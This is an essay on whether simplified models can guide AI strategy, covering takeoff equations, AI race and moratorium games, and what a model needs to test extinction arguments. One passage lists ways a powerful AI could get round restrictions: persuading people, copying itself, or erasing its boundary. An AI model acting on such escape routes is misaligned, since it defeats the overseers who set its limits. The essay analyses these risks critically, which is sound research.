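Software can improve quickly even when *r* is below 1, so a planner who checks only whether *r* is above 1 could miss a period of fast progress. Eth and Davidson also work through a case with *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, since they expect a much faster start once AI does the research. In that case, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

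### An infinity that nobody expects

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes in the infinity. Eth and Davidson do not, because they expect physical limits to slow progress eventually. Signals take time to travel through hardware, and a fixed amount of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms.

On Mäki's account, an absurd result need not discredit a model, just as evenly spaced stations don't discredit a metro map. But someone has to specify which results to discard and give a better reason than their absurdity. Otherwise a modeller could keep the believable results and drop the rest.

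Ord supplies a reason by finding out where the infinity comes from. The equation treats the feedback loop as continuous, so every tiny improvement goes to work on the next one immediately. A real developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He proves that if this time never falls below some fixed minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. Only finitely many trips fit into the time available, and each makes only a finite difference. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the power of *A* in his equation for the speed of progress, but the threshold is 1 on both definitions.)

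If *r* stays at 1.2 and nothing else changes except that improved software starts work only once every six months, then after nine generations, or 54 months, the software is about 780 times as efficient as at the start. In the continuous version it is nearly 30 billion times as efficient by then. Growth still accelerates in the slower version, from 69 per cent in the first six months to about 185 per cent in the last six. The loop itself therefore causes the acceleration, but efficiency becomes infinite in the continuous version because that version assumes the loop takes no time.

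Like instant adjustment in Mäki's example, that assumption removes a real process from the model. It does little harm to someone who wants to know whether progress would speed up, but it badly misleads someone who wants a date. Even a modest early gain, a 64-fold improvement, takes about 27 months in the continuous version and between 36 and 42 months in the other. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which would be a good use of the model even though nobody takes it literally.

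Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops applying there, and Ord recommends doing the same here. The equation could still describe most of the rise well, which would span a short period but a vast range of capability. He finds it plausible that growth speeds up while generation times shrink, settles at a fast but steady rate when they can shrink no further, and finally levels off.

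A measure can really become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. The meaning of a rise in *A* therefore depends on what *A* measures. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would. This definition is clear but, as they admit, hard to apply before AI does all the research.

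### What the equation shuts out

Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed, although they expect it to grow. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops, one through chip technology and one through chip production. Leaving out these two loops is isolation much as Mäki describes it. They lie outside the software loop, and the direction of the error is fairly clear, since growing hardware would make an explosion more likely. Eth and Davidson also ignore duplicated work, but they can say that allowing for it would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to steady exponential growth.

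Leaving out politics is harder to justify. Eth and Davidson assume that companies pursue their own short-term interests and that society does nothing to slow them down. They also describe how people might instead put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Progress could then stay close to a constant rate even if *r* would otherwise be well above or below 1. Someone studying the technology can treat such reactions as a disturbance, but a strategist has to account for them because the purpose of strategic advice is to change how people react.

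Other omissions change the loop itself. The equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by the same logic, enough first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. The equation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and keeps *r* constant however far the software has advanced.

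Pumping the air out of a tube doesn't change gravity. But if AI research depends on a few excellent ideas, or on large experiments, an equation that omits them describes a different research loop instead of isolating the real one. Cartwright has this sort of failure in mind when she warns that economic models often fail to isolate in the right way.

### What the commentary would have to state

In their extensive commentary, Eth and Davidson call their paper-writing example a toy model, list its simplifications, and explain that they want to alert people to a path the world may be on. They also defend the assumption that each doubling of cumulative research produces a set number of software doublings, partly by pointing out that the costs of transistors and solar panels fell in a similarly regular way for decades as cumulative production grew. They concede that an error in this assumption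 could overturn the whole analysis. Their model is a surrogate because they ask whether it resembles the real world and try to answer with data.

If someone else used the equation without this commentary, it could easily become a substitute. To prevent that, they would have to name the target, for instance the research done at leading AI companies once AI can do all of it. They would have to claim that the equation resembles this target in both links of the loop, with better software supplying more research and discoveries getting harder at the rate *r* describes, but make no such claim about the infinity. They would also have to say over what range of improvement *r* stays roughly constant, how long a generation takes, and why the equation can leave out experiments and differences in ability. Eth and Davidson discuss several of these points, but they acknowledge tremendous uncertainty about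 how far software could improve before reaching physical limits.

Commentaries also change with their audience. Mäki suspects that Schelling played down his ambitions for the checkerboard to give critics less to attack. Writers who address policymakers are tempted to claim more, because policymakers want to know what will happen and when. Eth and Davidson suggest in their summary that the first AI systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. That is a forecast, and a value of *r* above 1 is not enough to support it. At *r* = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, even the continuous equation takes more than two years to produce a 64-fold improvement. With a first doubling of one month, it takes less than five months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting speed, which Eth and Davidson take from a separate and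 rougher estimate of how much research AI systems could do once they replaced human researchers.

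## The view that unrealistic assumptions block the step to the real world

Nancy Cartwright accepts much of Mäki's comparison between models and experiments. She thinks it is unfair to criticise economic models merely for being unrealistic, just as it would be unfair to criticise Galileo for rolling balls down a plane that was too smooth. But she objects that the results of many models depend on unrealistic assumptions that do not remove any disturbance.

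### What a Galilean experiment needs

Galileo's experiments on falling bodies, like the coin and feather dropped in an emptied tube, were meant to isolate one cause by removing others. Cartwright (2005), in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*, a chapter of Fontaine and Leonard's *The Experiment in the History of Economics*, calls this method Galilean idealisation. It reveals a cause's tendency, which is what the cause contributes wherever it operates.

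Engineers who test a prototype need to know how the device will behave in use, so they make the test conditions as realistic as they can. Their results predict what will happen only in similar conditions, whereas Galileo's apply almost everywhere but don't by themselves predict the path of any real falling body. In Cartwright's view, experiments between these extremes usually give us little of either kind of knowledge. A model with two identical AI developers is too unrealistic to serve as a prototype test, so its value depends on whether it works like Galileo's experiment.

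Cartwright uses an example from physics to show how a model's result might not carry over to the real world. Suppose experimenters want to know how a body moves when no force pushes it along or slows it down, and for convenience they keep it on the surface of a smooth sphere. The body travels in a circle around the sphere, so they might conclude that inertia makes bodies move in circles, although it carries them in straight lines. The circle comes from inertia and the shape of the surface together. They could not have avoided this by removing the shape as well, because every surface has one. Cartwright calls a result like this overconstrained.

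### Few principles and many assumptions

*Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?* (Cartwright 2025) cites the economist Jonathan Gruber, who told his students that economics can explain a wide variety of phenomena with very few basic assumptions. Economists share only a few general principles, such as that people pursue their own interests and that markets reach some kind of equilibrium, and very little follows from these alone. A physicist who knows the masses of two bodies and the distance between them can use a known law to calculate the force. Economists have no comparable law connecting skills with jobs, so they have to describe a small imaginary economy in enough detail for the connection to follow.

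Cartwright's main example is a 1992 model by the economist Christopher Pissarides, who asked whether an otherwise temporary rise in unemployment could last because people lose skills while out of work. In *The Limits of Exact Science* (1999), she counts 16 assumptions in the simplest version. For example, everyone is in the job market for two periods, and there are always as many young workers as old ones. Each job lasts one period. A worker produces 2 units, except that an older worker who was unemployed in the previous period produces only 2*y*, where *y* is below 1 if people lose skills. Employers meet workers at random, and all workers have the same chance of finding a job.

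Let *f* be the share of workers who found jobs in the previous period. Half of today's job seekers are young and produce 2. The other half are old, and a share *f* of them have kept their skills. An employer who fills a job can therefore expect an output of

1 + *f* + *y*(1 − *f*).

If nobody loses skills, *y* is 1 and the expected output is always 2, whatever happened before. If *y* is 0.5, the expected output is 1.95 after a good period in which 90 per cent found work, but only 1.75 after a bad one in which half did. Opening a job costs the same in both cases, so employers open fewer jobs after a bad period, and unemployment persists.

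Some of the 16 assumptions are Galilean. Leaving out everything else that affects employers' profits removes other reasons for them to hire more or fewer people. But the working life of two periods is there because it makes last period's employment a complete record of who has kept their skills. It doesn't remove a disturbance, since workers in any economy must have careers of some length. Cartwright points out that when Pissarides lets workers search for jobs in different ways, he has to arrange other details just as carefully to get persistence again.

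We can usually assume that the colour of the laboratory walls doesn't affect a real experiment. But a model's results follow only from its assumptions, and the proof clearly uses the two-period careers. Cartwright's 2009 paper uses this point against Sugden too. In everyday induction, we generalise from one case to others that we have no reason to think are relevantly different, but we know that the imaginary economy differs from real ones in features that its result depends on.

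The example may not be as damaging as she suggests. The basic reason for the result is that a less skilled pool of workers makes hiring less profitable, and this is true however long careers last. But an economist who defends the model this way is relying on a plausible verbal argument, so the proof adds less support than it seemed to.

Even a better theory might not solve the problem. In the 2009 paper, Cartwright recalls John Stuart Mill's argument that upbringing and social institutions kept women from showing their natural capacity for original thought. On this view, institutions help to determine what a cause produces, so a modeller cannot treat them as interference and leave them out.

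### Assumptions that no theory of AI supplies

Race models use even fewer accepted principles than economic models do, because nobody has an established theory of how AI developers trade safety for speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both teams choose their level of safety at the same time. The case discussed earlier has public capabilities, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8.

Now suppose that the weaker team must announce its safety level first and cannot change it. The leader can always respond with a level that wins, and always prefers to win, so the weaker team gains nothing by cutting corners. It still benefits if its rival succeeds safely, and the more careful it is, the more careful the leader can be and still win. The weaker team therefore chooses a level of at least 0.8 and the leader chooses 1, which removes the danger.

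| Who chooses first | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at once** | 0.25 | 75% |
| **The leader** | 0.25 | 75% |
| **The weaker team** | 1 | 0% |

If the weaker team chooses first, neither the size of the lead nor the level of enmity matters, as long as enmity is below 1. No theory of AI determines who chooses first, and real developers revise their precautions many times. Choosing at the same time is not a neutral starting point like zero friction, because every game needs some order of moves. We therefore cannot conclude from this model alone that a narrow lead and strong enmity tend to make real races dangerous. What we know about companies, rather than the model, gives us good reasons to think that real developers are closer to the first row than the third, since companies can hide their decisions and go back on their promises.

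Takeoff models have similar problems. Eth and Davidson's equation keeps *r*, the returns to research, constant. Suppose instead that *r* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes as long as it would with *r* fixed at 1.2, but later doubling times are very different.

| | *r* stays at 1.2 | *r* falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| **Second doubling** | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
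| **Fifth doubling** | 3.8 months | 4.4 months |
| **Seventh doubling** | 3.0 months | 4.6 months |
| **Tenth doubling** | 2.1 months | 6.7 months |

Someone who measured *r* correctly at the start could conclude that progress would speed up for a while, but not that *r* would stay above 1 long enough for it to keep speeding up. Eth and Davidson's reasons for expecting regular returns come from outside the equation.

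### Models too simple to contain the danger

Cartwright's argument concerns models with too much of the wrong structure, but a model can also have too little structure to test a given claim. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would need to test an argument that AI could kill everyone. They begin with the example of a rocket aimed directly at the Moon, and the argument that it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test this argument, however accurately it represents the rocket. A model that includes the Moon's motion can still be inadequate, for instance if it leaves out the Moon's diameter.

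Their hypothesis builds on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They define the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, so it is not a forecast.

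Kovarik and colleagues take a common argument for the hypothesis and work out what a model would need to represent each step.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **People cannot specify their values perfectly** | Human concepts such as happiness are not basic elements of the model | An AI with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| **A slightly wrong goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings** | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of inert objects |
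| **Extreme disruption would kill everyone** | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which boats can crash |
| **A powerful AI could get round restrictions** | At least one of four ways round them | A model of the earth built in the game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, copy itself to another computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. Depending on which of these it represents, a model needs other agents who react flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the modelled world and open to attack, or possibilities unknown to the designer.

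The modeller must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are an accurate model of a game of chess, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. A rigorous proof also requires that outstanding experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker are simple enough for this, but the real world, which meets all the other conditions, is far too complicated.

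Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to analyse. Experiments are the obvious alternative, but they may involve building increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the disaster in question. Kovarik and colleagues raise the possibility, without proving it, that AI-caused extinction is invisible to current scientific methods. They also suggest that researchers might split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. That would be sensible, but it would require grounds for thinking the parts are independent. For example, how much an AI would disrupt its surroundings may depend on which restrictions it can escape.

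A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Chess has no position in which humanity dies out, so no study of chess could find one, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The post introducing *Extinction Risks from AI* online similarly argues that the usual methods of AI and computer science would probably have missed evidence of the risk even if it were real.

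Simple models that do end in disaster are no better as evidence if the modeller has assumed the disputed step. Kovarik and colleagues mention a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic. It represents the world as a list of numbers, one of which might be a person's well-being. The model can show what would happen if designers left some of these numbers out of the AI's goal, but not whether real designers would be unable to specify human values well enough.

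Race models make different claims, so they need different features. Kovarik and colleagues expect that a similar analysis of the risks created by competition would produce somewhat different conditions that are just as hard to meet. One condition is that a model testing whether rivals could keep an agreement to slow down must let them observe each other and respond over time. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not, so its lack of a lasting agreement is not evidence that real developers couldn't reach one.

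### Replies from the modellers

Modellers can point out that arguments in words have hidden assumptions too. The traditional story of an AI takeoff, in which each system builds a more capable successor, assumes that capable systems would want to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* challenges that assumption, arguing that an AI's incentives are more complicated. The modellers' reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects models and then trusts their own intuition about races. It does not show that a model's conclusion is true, though, and stating a doubtful assumption mathematically can give it more authority than it would have in conversation.

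A better reply is that models make their assumptions explicit. Anyone can change the order of moves in Armstrong and colleagues' race model and work out what happens, which would be much harder with an essay about rivalry. But a list of assumptions doesn't show which ones a result depends on. Cartwright complains that economists rarely present their models in a way that lets readers find this out, or see how far they could relax each assumption without losing the result. She concludes that this kind of economics isn't rigorous enough and that the proofs should be set out more formally. This reply therefore succeeds only where modellers have done that.

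Finally, an assumption may be harmless. Suppose that the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' race is (1 − *s*)² instead of 1 − *s*, so that the first small cuts in safety do little damage. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and both teams choosing at once, the leader's safety hardly changes, at 0.24, but the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The main result keeps its direction, because under any rule by which more safety means less risk, a bigger lead never makes the leader less careful. The weaker team would have to take more risk to overtake. The original risk rule is therefore harmless for judging whether a lead helps, but not for estimating how likely a disaster is.

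*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that economists do this kind of checking whenever they refine a model. Cartwright doubts that this is enough, because every version of a model may still be very different from any real economy. The paper's argument weakens hers where someone can prove that a whole class of assumptions gives the same result, as with the risk rule. But changing the order of moves removed the result.

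Some defenders of economics deny that models have to isolate anything. *Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines* argues against Cartwright that a good model essentially improves our knowledge of possible worlds. The economist Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues treat models as imaginary cases that people can compare with real ones. In passages that the blog The Incidental Economist quotes, they say that such a case cannot be wrong as long as the mathematics is correct. They admit that because nobody can refute such a model, economists risk nothing by applying it to remote problems, and each new application makes it more popular. Anyone who has a two-player game and wants to explain a rivalry faces the same temptation to apply the model.

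## The view that models only show what is possible

An imaginary case can be useful even if nobody claims it reveals a real tendency. Schelling claimed fairly little for his checkerboard. In a passage Sugden quotes, he suggests that very simple demonstrations can discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that", and that we can at least persuade ourselves that "certain mechanisms could work". His checkerboard provides a case in which sharp segregation comes from neither deliberate policy nor strong prejudice, and one such case is enough to discredit the belief that it must come from one of them.

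### Learning from a model that resembles nothing in particular

Daniel Hausman uses the term conceptual exploration for work that investigates a model's properties without asking how they relate to the real world. Mäki would call a model studied this way a substitute system. Conceptual exploration can still be valuable. Sugden points out that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem arguably showed that an established theory of social welfare was incoherent, and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's study of poker produced results that later proved useful in quite different fields. Some theorists want nothing more from their models. The game theorist Rubinstein (2026) writes that he never thought of a model as a description of the real world or a tool for prediction, and that in the early 1990s he began to view economic models as fables.

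A government needs more from a model than an illustrative story. Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* that even a model with no established resemblance to anything real can teach us about the world. He thinks we learn from a model when it justifies changing our confidence in a hypothesis, which can be about what is possible or necessary. For example, a policymaker who had thought that only racism could segregate a city might change her policies after seeing Schelling's checkerboard model. Casini's *Not-so-minimal Models* quotes Grüne-Yanoff's earlier definition of a minimal model as one that lacks any resemblance to the world, is not constrained by natural laws and isolates no real factor.

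One possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something must always happen or can never happen, provided the counterexample is coherent and nothing we know rules it out. But it doesn't show how often such cases occur. One possible careful race refutes the claim that every AI race must end in carelessness, whether careful races make up 1 per cent of the possibilities or 99 per cent.

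Philosophers also distinguish explaining how something could have happened from explaining how it did. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why some fish don't eat the cleaner fish that feed on their parasites. He did not know whether the conditions for his explanation held, so he listed them. For example, the parasites must harm the host, new cleaners must be hard or dangerous to find, and a cleaner must live long enough for the same host to use it repeatedly. As Grüne-Yanoff says, many people had probably thought that no such explanation was possible, and marine biologists now knew what to look for.

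Casini thinks minimal models can sometimes explain what actually happens. One of his examples is a simulated financial market in which some traders rely on an asset's underlying value and others follow the mood of the market. When too many follow the mood, prices become turbulent. The simulated prices also share statistical patterns with real ones, such as the tendency of large price changes to follow other large changes. This argument is reasonable in finance, where economists can compare the simulation with real prices, but it cannot yet be made for AI races.

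### Caricatures

Modellers make some false assumptions for emphasis. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, distinguish approximations, which distort the world as little as simplicity allows, from caricatures, which deliberately distort it to bring out one feature. Their example of a caricature is Michael Spence's 1974 model of education. Employers may value a degree because it shows what sort of person the student already was, rather than because students learn anything useful. To show this effect, Spence assumed that education does nothing for productivity. He didn't think this was even approximately true, but a more accurate model might have hidden the effect.

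Spence's caricature shows that degrees could raise people's pay even if students learned nothing useful. Saying that this accounts for part of what real graduates earn is a stronger claim. Gibbard and Varian think a caricature can support such a claim if the conclusion doesn't depend on the details, which a theorist can test by caricaturing the same feature in a different way. Until someone has done that, it is safer to treat the conclusion as a possibility.

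### A moratorium that serves a state's own interest

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every economically relevant mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Critics replied that any state that stopped would fall behind one that carried on, so racing is in each state's interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to show that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's interest. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the institute.)

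In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to pause or race. Four variables describe their situation:

- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage is how much better it is to win than to see the rival win safely. It runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.
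- Technological uncertainty makes the result of the race less predictable from the states' capabilities. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the states always builds it.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, which means no risk. A state that races is more likely to win, but its safety level is 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage.

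Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1, a value that Roussel and colleagues use. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. If losing control costs 5, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, so it would have done better to pause. The formulas give these payoffs for one of the states:

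| What happens | Cost of 1 | Cost of 5 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races alone** | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| **It pauses alone** | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state should race. At a cost of 5, each should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt. At a cost of 10, each should pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard gambles on overtaking it. With the winner's advantage and uncertainty unchanged, the four situations arise at these costs:

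| Situation | Equilibrium | Equal states | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Subversion** | Only the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. For equal states, it becomes an equilibrium at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6 if the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 or uncertainty doubles.

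A moratorium can therefore sometimes serve both states, provided that the modelled pause counts as a moratorium. That pause is odd because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. Suppose instead that nobody builds it during a mutual pause, that each state values this no more than a safe defeat, and that a state that breaks the pause is sure to win. Breaking the pause is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the cost of losing control, which is less than zero once that cost exceeds about 5.7. This threshold is higher than the earlier one of 1.6, but the claim that a moratorium can never serve a state's interest is still false.

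But few critics of a moratorium need to claim "never". Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Their model supports this warning over a wide range of costs. At a cost of 5, a state whose rival is racing gets −0.43 if it pauses and −0.33 if it races too.

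### From possible to plausible

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a poll that year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Later in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and governments began to set up AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues conclude that, if the other variables stay the same, the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume.

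This is a claim about real states, and a counterexample cannot support it. An argument about how close real states are to a threshold depends heavily on whether the risk from racing is really 15 per cent, which hardly matters for a possibility result. Roussel and colleagues derive that figure loosely from surveys of researchers whose answers varied widely.

The opinion evidence is also hard to translate into the model. The model defines the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of winning, so if governments come to expect more from superintelligence, that could offset their fears. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

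People who tell a pollster that they are worried may also mean that a disaster is likely, rather than that it would be especially bad. The difference matters in this model because a higher risk could make an agreement to pause easier to keep but a unilateral pause harder to justify. If the risk from racing doubles to 30 per cent, equal states can sustain a mutual pause when the severity of a disaster is 0.6, instead of 1.6. But a state facing a racing rival will now pause only if the severity is above 21, instead of 8.9, because the equations assume that taking more risk also makes a state faster.

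Roussel and colleagues accept that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy, so they also point to government action. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments can also hold summits and fund safety institutes while racing as fast as before. Better evidence would show how governments themselves rank the four outcomes in the payoff table, for instance through decisions to give up a real advantage to reduce a shared risk. It would also have to show that governments don't value winning more than they used to.

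### Is possibility too cheap?

A modeller who can choose any assumptions can show that almost anything is possible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can never gain more than 1 by winning, while the harm from losing control has no upper limit. Pausing must therefore be worthwhile if the harm is great enough, which is clear without equations. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we learn nothing from a model if everyone already believes that what it describes is possible.

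Other critics doubt that a minimal model can establish even a possibility by itself. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) argues that such models teach us nothing about real targets unless we add information or assumptions about them. Fumagalli defends a similar view of claims about what is objectively possible. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling points out that a coherent story can still describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that others have foreseen, and readers can follow the plot without learning whether anyone could see the future. She therefore asks what background knowledge would make a believable model good evidence of possibility, and what kind of possibility is at issue.

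A moratorium is possible in the relevant sense if real states could agree to it and keep to it. The mathematics shows only that a mutual pause is consistent with self-interest under certain assumptions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough, since states might still be unable to check that a rival has stopped. Showing that a moratorium is possible in this stronger sense also requires evidence about inspections and past treaties.

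Even so, a result that is easy to produce can matter when a policy debate rests on a claim of inevitability. Suppose a government refuses to negotiate because it believes that racing is every state's best choice whatever the circumstances. A single counterexample refutes that belief. The government may still be right to refuse, but it has to argue that losing control would not be bad enough to deter racing, that the winner would gain too much or that nobody could verify a pause, and its critics can dispute each claim with evidence. The same model also contradicts campaigners who say that a rational state would never race, because both states should race when the cost is 1.

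## Do conclusions about racing survive a change of model?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether two states should race or pause depends on how bad losing control would be. Other models of AI rivalry differ in their basic assumptions as well as their numbers. In one, somebody is bound to build AGI, while in another both sides can stop. Philosophers call a conclusion robust if it still holds when a model's assumptions change. Strategists could act on a robust conclusion about racing without first deciding which model was right.

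### When agreement between models counts as evidence

Sugden doubted that such checks help us reason about the world, since they only compare models with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, answer that a model is an aid to reasoning, like pen and paper for multiplying large numbers. If a model's assumptions were all true and its mathematics correct, its conclusion would be true of the world. But some assumptions are always false, and the conclusion may depend on them. A modeller who reaches the same conclusion from different false assumptions learns that it probably doesn't depend on those assumptions, and can reasonably trust it more without collecting new data.

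This works only if the models share some realistic assumption. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. One of their examples is the finding that firms cluster together when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport is cheap. In some versions of the model, transport costs rise linearly with distance. In others, part of the cargo is lost on the way, like a melting iceberg. Neither is accurate, but both include the realistic assumption that sending goods further costs more. Firms cluster in both versions, so the result does not depend on the exact form of the costs.

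Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that models are rarely independent of each other. Modellers take their assumptions from a common toolbox, so several models can agree because they share an error. Some false assumptions also remain untested however much modellers check. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that a few variations on a model, all drawn from one standard toolbox, are not independent evidence. They reply that confidence comes in degrees, and that it should grow when researchers with different backgrounds vary the assumptions and some of those researchers try to make the result fail.

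They also accept that robustness does not make up for false core assumptions. According to one theorem about auctions, several kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. This result holds under many changes to the model but fails if the bidders' valuations are linked, so its robustness to other changes does not help a seller whose bidders influence each other.

The core assumptions of race models are hard to agree on. Strategists dispute whether AGI is inevitable and whether a rival would ever hold back, whereas nobody disputes that transport costs money. Comparing race models is therefore more likely to identify the assumption behind a conclusion than to prove the conclusion.

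### If somebody is certain to build AGI

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is smaller than *A* if the race is worth winning. If either country accelerates, both also lose *c* because of the danger. Countries on the same path are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*.

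Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Accelerating adds 16 to a country's expected prize in either column. If the rival holds back, accelerating also creates the danger, so it pays only if *c* is below 16. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

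(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is higher than this, the payoffs have the order of a stag hunt, and both countries can hold back in equilibrium.

In the right-hand column, *c* appears in both entries, so it does not affect the choice. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should always do the same, however great the danger. The danger affects only how likely the rival must be to hold back before the country should hold back too. With these numbers, that probability must be above 16/*c*, which is 80 per cent when *c* is 20 and 20 per cent when *c* is 80.

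As in Roussel and colleagues' model, one side still builds the technology safely when both hold back, so restraint does not delay anything the countries want. The result therefore supports an agreement to develop AGI carefully, but it does not directly support one to leave AGI unbuilt.

### If both sides can leave it unbuilt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to two writers who think a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence could not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that has lost the race cannot retaliate.

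Two sides each decide whether to build an AI. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that keeps control of its AI gains *W*, and its rival loses *W*. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides lose *D*.

When the other side pauses, building alone is worth

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

Pausing is worth 0, so building pays only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. Adding *qW* to both sides gives *W* > *q*(*W* + *D*), which means that the temptation to break the pause disappears once *q* is above

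*W*/(*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 per cent. Below the crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. Ash's 50 per cent is correct if *D* equals *W*, meaning that doom would be as bad as winning would be good, so his disagreement with the essay is largely about values. One reader of the essay suggested that winning might be that good.

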